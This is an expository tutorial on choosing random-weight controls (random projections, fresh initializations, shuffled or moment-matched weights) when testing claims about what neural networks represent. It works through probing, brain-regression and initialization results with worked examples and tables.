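# Choosing a random-weight control for a claim about neural network representations

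## What a random-weight control is for

A random-weight control is a neural network with some or all of its learned weights replaced by random numbers. Researchers repeat their analysis of the trained network on this control to test a representation claim, which is a claim that a network's internal activations contain, organize or use some information. Such claims usually imply that training put the information there. A typical claim is that a language model represents grammar, or that its activations on a sentence resemble the brain activity of a person reading that sentence.

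A neural network processes an input through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as setting negative values to zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The weights are random before training. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Training doesn't change the architecture, which includes the number and size of the layers, how they connect and, in the transformers behind current language models, the attention mechanism that lets the activations for one word draw on those for other words. A language model also has an embedding table, which gives each token (a word or a piece of one) its own list of numbers. These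 numbers are weights too, so training changes them.

A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations the input produces in that layer. Neuroscientists use the word in much the same way. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a guide to one of the methods below, treats the list of activity levels across recording sites in a brain region as that region's representation of a stimulus.

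### Scoring a representation

The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a labeled property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They keep the network's weights frozen and score the probe by its accuracy on examples it has not seen.

Regression onto brain recordings works the same way with a different target. People read or hear sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The network processes the same sentences, and a regression predicts the recorded responses from the network's activations. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data, as in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026).

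Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting a map between them. It measures how different the network's activation patterns are for every pair of stimuli and does the same for the brain's. The score is the correlation between the two sets of differences. As *Representational geometry* points out, this means researchers don't have to decide which unit of the network corresponds to which spot in the brain.

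A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognizable concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of scoring this. A language model writes an explanation of when a direction is active, and the explanation scores highly if it picks out the pieces of text that activate the direction.

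A readout is a fitted tool, such as a probe or a regression, that turns activations into a score. It has its own parameters, which researchers train on the labels or recordings they are interested in, so some of the score can come from the readout itself.

### Why chance is the wrong comparison

Suppose a probe reads a yes-or-no property of sentences from a trained network with 82% accuracy, on a dataset where half the answers are yes, so guessing would give 50%. The same probe gets 75% on the same architecture with untrained random weights, so 25 of the 32 points above guessing were there before training. Only the remaining 7 points, the trained network's score minus the control's score under the same readout, can be attributed to training.

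A probe can do well on an untrained network because the network still processes the real input. Multiplying a sentence's representation by a random matrix scrambles the information but rarely erases it. Sentences with different words still produce different patterns, and a trained probe can use those differences to detect a property that tends to go with particular words. Parra notes that a randomly initialized transformer also has a tokenizer fitted to real text, positional structure, attention to earlier words, random nonlinear features and, once the analysis begins, a fitted readout. Parra therefore treats random-weight models as a matched reference for what training adds and warns against treating their performance as chance level. The problem extends well beyond probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers cases in which randomized networks yield plausible explanations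 under most of the popular methods.

Comparison with chance is still useful for checking the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the control tasks of John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave words random labels that a probe could get right only by memorizing them. They then subtracted accuracy on the random labels from accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores high on both is too powerful for its accuracy to be good evidence about the network. But the probe in the example above could easily pass this check without supporting the claim about training, since the probe on the untrained network might pass too. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), written for models of brain-wave recordings, separates the two checks. It uses permuted labels to test whether the score depends on the labels or merely on the probe's capacity, and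 random initialization to test whether the score depends on the pretrained weights.

### Loose and tight controls

A control should match the trained network in everything except the factor claimed to explain the result. The gap between the two networks' scores then measures what that factor contributes. If the networks differ in other ways too, the gap combines the effects of all the differences, and the scores don't show how much each one contributes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* bases its statistical test on a similar principle, using control networks that preserve the architecture and disrupt the mechanism under study. It adds that researchers should report which control they chose, because different controls address different questions.

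A loose control removes more than the factor the claim credits, so the trained network can outperform it for an irrelevant reason and make an unfounded claim look supported. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) probes the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, for elements of storytelling such as time and character. Its control consists of random vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same variance as the real activations. These vectors contain no information about the text, so even an untrained BERT would probably beat them, because its activations depend on the words it is given. The control is a fair check that the probe can't predict the labels from noise, but it doesn't show whether BERT learned anything about stories.

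A control that is too tight leads to the opposite mistake. It keeps part of what the claim credits, so a real effect can look absent. The invented network scored 82% trained and 75% untrained. Suppose a third version, with the trained embedding table and random weights everywhere else, scores 80%. Someone who claims that training made the property readable, and uses this version as the control, will find a gap of only 2 points and may well abandon the claim. But the embedding table was also learned in training, and it accounts for 5 of the 7 points that training added.

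If the claim is instead that the layers above the embeddings compute the property, the right control is the version with trained embeddings, because it removes only those layers' learned weights. The fully untrained network is too loose for this claim, since its 7-point gap also includes what the trained embeddings contribute. The same control can therefore be loose for one claim and tight for another.

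Researchers who study the wiring of the brain faced this problem earlier. *Null models in network neuroscience* (Váša and Mišić, 2022) places randomized brain networks on a spectrum from liberal ones, which hold few properties fixed, to conservative ones, which hold many fixed. Each property a control preserves is one the control can't be used to test, so a more conservative control isn't necessarily more rigorous. A control that preserved every property would be the trained network itself, and the gap between the two would be zero whether or not the claim was true.

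An explicit list of what a control preserves helps a reader work out which claims it can test. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, give such a list for a control that permutes the columns of a small network's last weight matrix. The permutation preserves the value of every entry, the matrix's norms, its singular values (how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions) and all the network's other parameters. It changes the function the network computes, and anyone can recalculate that change exactly.

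### Present, made available, used

Researchers who find a physical quantity such as energy in a model's activations tend to conclude that the model "has learned, represents, and uses" it (Liao and Cao, 2026, *The Objective Decides*). Those are three separate claims, and a random-weight control provides direct evidence about only one of them.

That the information is present is the weakest. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines it through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: a representation encodes a property if the mutual information between them exceeds some small threshold. The definition involves no probe. It is also easy to satisfy, because a network computes its activations h from the input x and so cannot hold more information about a property z than the input does:

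I(h; z) ≤ I(x; z)

An untrained network may pass along much of the information in its input. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of the literature on probes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input.

Training can change how easily a limited readout recovers information, and a claim that training made something available is a claim about a particular kind of readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with one simple nonlinear step, which keeps h if it is positive and otherwise returns 0, recovers f₁ except when both features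 are on. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. To someone using only a linear probe, the features would look half missing, although nearly all the information is there. If training rearranged the storage so that a linear probe also explained 95%, it would have added hardly any information, but the claim that it made the features linearly available would still be true.

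Random-weight controls test the claim that training made information easier to read from a network's representations. When a control matches the trained network, that claim fails, at least for the readout used, but the information is still present in the trained network. Similarly, a low probe score is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read.

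Whether the network uses the information is a further matter. A researcher's probe may find something in a layer that all the later layers ignore. Belinkov describes this as a question that early work on probing largely took for granted, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make it a principle to separate the information that is decodable from the information that downstream computation actually decodes. The usual test is to intervene. In the version that Liao and Cao use, the researcher

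1. finds the direction in the activations along which a probe reads the property,
2. overwrites the activation's value along that direction with the value from a different input,
3. runs the rest of the network and checks whether the output shifts as the new value would predict.

Randomizing the whole network cannot replace this test, because a network with random weights no longer performs the task, so it has no competent behavior that the information could support. A large gap does not establish use either, and is at most a reason to look for it. Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels, with statistical presence at the bottom, causal use at the fifth and a full account of the mechanism at the top. A successful probe sits near the bottom, however high its accuracy.

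### The controls

Most of the controls that researchers call "random-weight" are one of six kinds, which differ in how much of the trained network they keep.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection: the input, or its embedding, times a random matrix | The input and, if the matrix is large enough, the approximate distances between inputs | All layers, nonlinearities and attention, with everything learned in them |
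| Fresh initialization: a new draw from the distribution used before training | The architecture and the starting scale of the weights | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Shuffled weights: the trained values, rearranged within each matrix | The exact set of values in each matrix, and so its mean, variance and overall norm | Which weight connects which units, and any pattern across rows or columns |
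| Moment-matched weights: random draws with each trained matrix's mean and variance | The average and spread of the weights in each matrix, up to sampling error | The arrangement, and the exact values, including any unusually large ones |
| Covariance-matched weights: random draws with the trained matrix's correlations between input dimensions | Which combinations of inputs each matrix tends to amplify or ignore | What each individual unit computes, and how units fit together across layers |
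| One layer randomized | The learned weights of every other layer | That layer's learned function, and its fit with the layers above |

A step-0 checkpoint contains the weights the trained network started from, whereas a fresh initialization is a new draw from the same distribution. Step-0 weights are available only if the developers saved them, as they did for the Pythia language models that Heap and colleagues study. A fresh initialization requires only the architecture, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used one after the trained weights had been lost. For a single layer, re-initialization restores its step-0 values, while re-randomization draws new random ones. Papers use these terms differently. Heap and colleagues, for example, use "re-randomized" for whole networks with moment-matched weights and either random or trained embeddings.

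A two-by-two matrix can show how the three controls that borrow statistics from the trained weights differ. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, with trained weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The layer responds only to the first input, and its units always give opposite values before any nonlinearity. Shuffling rearranges the numbers 2, −2, 0 and 0, and ten of the twelve possible arrangements make the layer respond to the second input. Moment matching draws four new numbers with mean 0 and variance 2, so the layer almost always responds to the second input. Covariance matching draws each unit's first weight with variance 4 and its second with variance 0, so the layer still ignores the second input but its units no longer give opposite values. The covariance-matched control therefore keeps too much of the trained layer's structure to test a claim that training taught the layer which input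 to ignore. It is the best of the three for testing a claim about how the two units work together, because the other two would usually also change what the layer responds to.

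## Random projections of the inputs

The simplest control tests whether the information was already in the input. It applies the same readout to the input itself, or to a random transformation of it, instead of to the trained network's activations. If a probe can sort sentences by topic from a list of the words in them, its success on a language model's activations is weak evidence that the model learned topics.

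For text, the usual raw-input control is TF-IDF. It turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is based on how often the word occurs in the text, with more weight given to words that few texts contain. The list ignores word order and contains nothing the network learned. Researchers usually apply a random linear projection to make the list the same length as the network's activation vector. Another version of the control keeps the network's trained token embeddings and passes them through upper layers with random weights.

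An untrained embedding table is a random projection. A token can be written as a list with a 1 in its own position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying that list by a random matrix gives the token's row of random numbers, just as looking up the token in an untrained table does.

### Why a random projection keeps so much

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma puts a number on how little a random projection distorts. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, state it for n points in a space of any dimension and any error ε between 0 and 1. If

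k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then some linear map into k dimensions keeps the squared distance between every pair of points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For 1,000 points and an error of 20%, the numerator is 4 × 6.908 = 27.63 and the denominator is 0.02 − 0.00267 = 0.01733, so k must be at least 1,595. That covers all 499,500 pairs. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 sentences described by 30,000 TF-IDF values each still need only 1,595 dimensions. A million sentences need twice as many.

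The proof finds the map by drawing projections at random. At this k, the chance that the error for a given pair exceeds ε is at most 2/n². Summing this bound over all pairs guarantees only a 1 in n chance that a single draw works for every pair, so the draw may need to be repeated. Doubling k, to about 3,200 here, cuts the chance that a single draw fails to below one in a million. Most pairs have a much smaller error than the worst pair. With a matrix of normally distributed entries, the typical error in a squared distance is about √(2/k), or 5% at 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller BERT model.

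A linear probe benefits because its decisions depend on distances. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum, w·x, with a threshold. That sum can be written as

w·x = (‖w‖² + ‖x‖² − ‖w − x‖²) / 2

All three terms are squared distances between w, x and the origin, so a good projection roughly preserves them. Examples far from the probe's boundary therefore stay on the correct side. If the projection has at least as many dimensions as the input, it almost certainly loses no information, and a linear probe can do exactly as well on the projected input as on the original.

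A linear probe on a random linear projection can't do better than one on the input itself, because it is still a linear function of the input. If the random layer includes a nonlinear step, the probe can do better, even though the layer hasn't learned anything. For example, if two inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, no linear probe on the inputs gets all four cases right. But if one unit computes a − b, another computes b − a, and both set negative results to zero, their sum is the label. A wide enough random layer will contain units close to these.

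### Random layers over trained words

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested how much trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single list of numbers, gain over random ones. All their random encoders started from pretrained word vectors, which are computed from which words occur together in large collections of text. The simplest encoder multiplied each 300-number word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers and pooled the results across the sentence. Two others were random recurrent networks, which read the words in order and carry a running state. They trained only a logistic regression on top of each encoder.

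On ten tasks, including sentiment, question type and paraphrase, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, though its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage. The random projection was excellent at tasks about which words were present. It identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 97.1% of the time, against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. It scored 49.8%, no better than guessing, at detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped, while the best random recurrent network scored 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%. Since the random encoders all used trained word vectors, these results show how little the trained encoders added beyond those vectors. They don't measure how much training contributed to the word vectors.

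*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses a similar control for a claim about grammar. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The probe is a linear transformation of a model's activations, trained to make the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them in the tree. Hewitt and Manning applied it to BERT and to ELMo, an earlier language model with recurrent layers above a word layer that doesn't use context. Their strongest control, Proj0, is a random recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word layer, although its name suggests a linear projection.

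| Representation | Word layer | Layers above | Links recovered | Root word found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | None | None | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word layer | Trained | None | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Proj0 | Trained | Random | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo's first recurrent layer | Trained | Trained | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | Trained | Trained | 82.5% | 89.4% |

ELMo's first recurrent layer recovers 50.2 points more of the links than its word layer does, and random weights alone account for 33 of those points. On finding the root, the word at the top of the tree, random weights account for only 10.1 of 32.2 points. Random weights probably help more with links because the word layer has no information about position. Nearly half of all links join neighboring words, so any layer that mixes neighbors helps a great deal. Identifying the root depends more on the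 words themselves. The learned weights thus account for about a third of the improvement on links and two thirds on the root, although their gap over Proj0 is similar, at 17.2 and 22.1 points.

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles when they are square. Across labeling tasks such as parts of speech and semantic roles, the full model had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.4, compared with 75.4 for the word layer alone. The random version also beat the word layer, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement over that layer.

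That result looks less impressive beside another baseline, in which Tenney and colleagues let the probe learn a small filter over the word layer. A filter that saw one word on either side closed 72% of the same gap, and one that saw two words on either side closed 79%. A probe could therefore learn to extract much of what ELMo's learned weights contributed from adjacent words, even though random weights didn't extract it. Distant words provide better evidence that ELMo learned sentence structure. When eight words separated a word from the one it depended on, the full model's score was only 7 points lower than for adjacent words, while the scores of the random version and the small filters fell rapidly.

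### Language models against their own embeddings

A well-known claim is that language models contain a rough map of the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes on Llama-2 recover the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. They probed from the first layer upward, so they didn't measure what probes could recover from the inputs before any processing. Barenholtz made that comparison in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), using their 39,585 places and 37,539 people. Scores are R², the share of the variation that the probe explains.

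| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2, embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2, embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The averaged embeddings are the fairer control, since most names span several tokens and the last one may be only a fragment. They get well over half of layer 24's score on all three targets. Much of the remaining gap comes from placing things in the right country or century. A predictor that knows only each place's country reaches 0.96 on latitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for layer 24 and 0.10 for the averaged embeddings, so the upper layers add some finer geographic detail.

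Barenholtz also tried static vectors trained on Wikipedia that represent a specific person or place instead of the words in its name. On the items they cover, these vectors reach 0.79 on both coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, and the year-of-death score is indistinguishable from Llama-2's. They are too strict a control for the claim that Llama-2's layers identify who a name refers to, because each vector is already matched to the right person or place. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support this kind of decoding, not as a fair comparison with the network.

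Two other papers make the same comparison with simpler features. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for ten emotions, where guessing gives 10%. TF-IDF scores 54.6%, the model's token embeddings 54.5% and its eleventh layer 63.6%. The eleventh layer beats guessing by about 54 points, but only about 9 of those points depend on the model's layers, so a comparison with guessing alone would overstate how much the layers add to the representation of emotion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probes for how demanding a question is. Its probe reaches 90%, compared with 73% for TF-IDF and 16.7% for guessing.

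*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports the AUC of probes that detect flattering or overly agreeable responses. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On Gemma, TF-IDF comes within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe, so the probe could be detecting little more than wording. On Llama, TF-IDF falls short by 0.03 to 0.08. The gap also varies with the property being probed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) finds that TF-IDF alone reaches 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, both of which have distinctive vocabularies. On sentiment it reaches 0.83, against 0.97 for activations, because a phrase like "not bad" means something that its separate words don't.

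*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier given only the text. This is a sensible minimum, but a probe that fails the test may still be detecting something the model represents, because the dataset may be too easy to show it.

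Simple input features can also explain a random network's performance. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that sentence length and position in the passage fully accounted for an untrained GPT2-XL's success at predicting people's brain responses to sentences. The network's nonlinear step turns values that average zero into values with a positive average. Summing these over a sentence gives a larger total for longer sentences, so a regression can recover the length. Trained embeddings are a harder baseline to beat. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), BERT's contextual layers carried some information about brain activity that its static embeddings lacked, but had no broad advantage across the brain.

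### Where the word knowledge sits

Using random instead of trained embeddings in the control can reverse the conclusion. For example, a probe might be trained to tell animals from tools on 500 words and tested on 500 new ones. If the trained network's embeddings already put "hammer" near "saw", and its upper layers only copy them, the probe might classify 90% of the new words correctly.

With fully random weights, the probe scores about 50% on the new words. Before projection, the squared distance between any two different tokens is 2, and a random projection roughly preserves that. "Hammer" ends up no closer to "saw" than to "horse", so what the probe learned about one word doesn't help it classify another. The 40-point gap is good evidence that training taught the network about animals and tools, but this control is too weak to show that the upper layers compute the distinction.

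With trained embeddings and random upper layers, the control might also score 90%. This control suits a claim about the upper layers, but it is too strict for the claim that the network learned the distinction at all, since the embeddings were learned too. The fully random control may score nearly as high as the trained network if the same words appear in the probe's training and test sets, because the probe can memorize a label for each word's random vector.

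Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested whether pretraining alone teaches a model who did what to whom in a sentence. They froze the layers above the embeddings in small pretrained transformers and trained the token embeddings and a linear readout on questions about sentences. Their control, which did the same with random layers, scored 24 to 26 on F1, against 36 to 45 for the pretrained models. Training the embeddings in both cases removes one unfair advantage. But the pretrained models' embeddings started from pretrained values and the control's from random ones, so some of the 12-to-19-point gap could still come from word knowledge in the embeddings rather than from the layers. Random layers above the pretrained embeddings would be a better control for the claim about the layers.

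Subtracting scores can also hide what a layer adds. If the embeddings and an upper layer both score 80% but get different examples right, the gap is zero even though the layer adds something. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead measure what a representation adds to the information already in the baseline. With static word embeddings as the baseline, they found that properties such as part of speech remain accessible in deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

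### Matching the number of dimensions

A linear probe has one weight per feature, so a wider representation gives it more parameters to fit. With fewer examples than features, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* has 784 questions and 2,048 features, so it reduces the activations to 16 dimensions before fitting its probe.

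A difference in width can also create a gap between a network and its control. When Wieting and Kiela tested classifying questions by type, pooled word vectors with 300 numbers scored 81.5%, 9.3 points below InferSent, which uses 4,096 numbers. The random projection to 4,096 numbers scored 88.8%, 2 points below InferSent. Most of the apparent benefit of training the encoder disappeared when the control had the same width, so Wieting and Kiela recommend a random projection of equal dimension as the baseline. A linear projection followed by averaging gives a linear classifier nothing it couldn't already get from the narrower average. The improvement must therefore come from nonlinear steps, such as taking each feature's maximum across the words, or from how the classifier fits the larger set of features.

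The alternative is to shrink the network's representation. Barenholtz reduced Llama-2's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 300, the width of the word vectors, and R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Little of Llama-2's lead over the word vectors therefore comes from its greater width.

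## Freshly initialized networks

Unlike a random projection, a freshly initialized network includes the effects its architecture has on an input before any learning. The nonlinear step in each layer creates new features from the previous layer's features. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image or recording, so each activation depends on a neighborhood. A recurrent layer's activations depend on word order. Attention contributes less before training because small random weights give nearly equal scores to all the words a position can draw on, so an untrained transformer roughly averages them.

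With the same input, readout and number of features throughout, the untrained network's lead over a random projection measures what the architecture contributes.

### Untrained sentence encoders

Researchers who probed recurrent networks in 2018 found that the architecture contributed a great deal. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, tested sentence encoders on ten tasks, before and after training them for purposes such as translation. All the encoders read the same pretrained word vectors, so only the layers above those vectors were ever untrained. These are the accuracies on five of the tasks, in percent:

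| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained convolutional | Untrained recurrent | Recurrent, trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 17.1 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Whether two neighboring words are swapped | 50.8 | 62.0 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1 | 30.3 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top-level structure of the sentence | 68.1 | 47.5 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
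| Whether one noun or verb is out of place | 54.2 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

An average of word vectors contains no information about word order, so it can't reveal a swap. The trained recurrent network beats this average by 22.9 points, and an untrained one with random weights beats it by 19.8. The untrained network's advantage depends on how the encoder combines its states into a single vector. The recurrent networks in the table take each unit's maximum across the sentence. An untrained network that used only its final state scored 49.8% on swaps, no better than guessing.

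Training the network to translate did not improve its detection of out-of-place words. Conneau and colleagues couldn't explain how the untrained network did so well. In a preliminary check, its classifier labeled 83% of the sentences as altered when only 52% were, and its errors followed no clear pattern. Without the untrained control, the trained network's score of 73.2% would have looked like good evidence that it had learned which words make sense together.

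In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomized the word embeddings as well. They probed LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 finer labels that describe a word's role in its sentence. They also varied how much labeled data the probe had. Their baseline gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

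| Task and share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained, first recurrent layer | Language model, better layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

The untrained network comes close to the language model when the probe is trained on all the data, but falls below a baseline that ignores context when the probe gets only 1%. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was reading the neighboring words from the untrained network's activations and memorizing which tags went with each combination, which takes many examples. They tested this by training a probe to name the neighboring words, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. Training the network had therefore made grammar readable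 from a few examples, and a researcher who ran the comparison only with the full dataset would have missed most of that. The gap is worth reporting for at least two sizes of probe training set.

### Untrained networks that hear speech and music

*Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech* (Millet and King, 2021) made a similar comparison with brain recordings, using functional MRI scans of 102 Dutch speakers who each listened to 60 sentences. The 30 networks shared one architecture, with three convolutional layers, a recurrent layer and a fully connected layer. Six were untrained. The others were trained in groups of six to transcribe Dutch, English or Bengali, or to classify everyday sounds.

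Almost any description of a sound will predict some brain activity, because the brain responds to volume and to the onset of a sound. Millet and King therefore used mel filterbanks as their baseline. These measure the energy in each frequency band in a way that imitates the inner ear, without using a network. Adding the untrained network's activations to the filterbanks significantly improved the predictions. The early layers helped most around the auditory cortex, and the deepest layers helped across more regions. The correlation between predicted and actual activity reached 0.42 in the superior temporal lobe. Training on Dutch improved the predictions from every layer except the first (p < 10⁻⁶ for each).

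Some of the improvement over the filterbanks may come from the combined representation having more features, rather than from convolution. A random projection of the filterbanks to the same width would have shown how much the extra features mattered. The results may also understate the contribution of training, since even the Dutch networks got 59% of words wrong on their own test set.

Training made a clearer difference in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024), which recorded from electrodes inside the brains of seven epilepsy patients as they watched movies. Trained models of vision, language or both predicted activity better than randomly initialized ones at all 278 electrodes in the direct comparison, with correlations 0.107 higher on average. So untrained networks can predict brain activity better than simple acoustic features do and still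 do much worse than trained networks.

An untrained network's performance depends on how closely its architecture suits the task. *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification* (Pons and Serra, 2018) compared several untrained convolutional networks with MFCCs, a standard summary of a sound's frequency content.

| Task | MFCCs | Best untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
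| Rhythm and tempo | 63.25% | 89.82% | 93.7% |
| Everyday sounds | 65.49% | 70.74% | 73% |
| Musical genre | 53.44% | 59.65% | 82.1% |

The best untrained network for rhythm first adds up the energy at all frequencies and then applies long filters along the time axis. This design already captures much of what matters for tempo, so training could add little. No comparable design was available for genre. Part of the untrained networks' lead over the MFCCs probably comes from width, since the networks had about 3,500 features and the MFCCs had 120. Pons and Serra left out batch normalization, which can make one clip's features depend on the other clips processed with it.

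### The initialization scheme

Two researchers can both report an "untrained" version of the same network but have used quite different weights. The distribution of the weights determines how the size of the activations changes from layer to layer. This change is simple to calculate for a layer with n inputs (its fan-in), no biases, and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around 0 and has variance σ², and let q be the mean squared activation entering the layer.

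1. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. The variances of the terms add up, so the sum has mean 0 and variance nσ²q.
2. The sum's distribution is symmetric around zero, so the ReLU removes half of its mean square on average.
3. The mean squared activation leaving the layer is therefore q′ = (nσ²/2) q.

A variance of 2/n gives q′ = q, so the activations keep their size at any depth. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) proposed this rule to stop signals from growing or shrinking exponentially. Its derivation was heuristic, and Nguyen (2021) supplied the proof in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*.

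The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, gives a different default for a linear layer, which is to draw the weights from a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n. A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so these weights have variance 1/(3n), and each layer divides the mean squared activation by six.

| Weight variance | Change in mean square per layer | Mean square after ten layers | Typical activation after ten layers |
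|---|---|---|---|
| 2/n | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1/n | divided by 2 | divided by 1,024 | divided by 32 |
| 1/(3n) | divided by 6 | divided by 60,466,176 | divided by 7,776 |

Biases, the constants that units add to their sums, stop the shrinkage without preserving the signal. PyTorch draws them from the same range as the weights. *Adaptive Signal Variances* (2020) includes random biases of this kind in its derivation. Since they are independent of the weights, their variance simply adds to that of the weighted sum, and the rule becomes

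q′ = q/6 + 1/(6n)

The activations now shrink only until q reaches 1/(5n). With 512 units per layer and inputs whose mean square is 1, this takes about six layers, and after ten layers q is about 0.0004. But the biases are the same for every input, so they cancel out of the difference between two inputs' activations, and the mean square of that difference still shrinks at least sixfold per layer. For two unrelated inputs, after ten layers it is less than a ten-thousandth of the mean squared activation, so the last layer gives almost the same output for every input.

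Zhang and Bowman set the biases to zero and drew the weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, their software's default for a layer of any width. These weights have a variance of 1/300. In a ReLU network, that variance would preserve the mean square of the activations in layers with 600 inputs and quadruple it in layers with 2,400.

If a claim is about what training added, the control should use the same initialization scheme as the trained network. This is easy to get wrong because code that rebuilds an architecture but omits its developers' initialization step uses the library's defaults without warning.

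### Why depth makes inputs look alike

Even with a variance of 2/n and no biases, a deep random network makes different inputs look increasingly similar. One measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation patterns. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If two inputs to a wide random ReLU layer have cosine c, the outputs have cosine

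c′ = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) / π

The weight variance doesn't appear in this formula, because rescaling all the weights changes the length of both patterns and leaves the angle alone. The cosine rises because the ReLU leaves no negative values, so even unrelated patterns overlap. Applying the formula repeatedly to two pairs of inputs, one unrelated and one fairly similar, gives:

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
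|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Similar pair | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The two pairs start 0.49 apart and finish less than 0.03 apart. Their order never changes because c′ always increases with c, so in an infinitely wide network of this kind, RSA with cosines and a rank correlation would give every layer the same score as the raw input. In a network of ordinary width, random variation can hide differences as small as 0.03.

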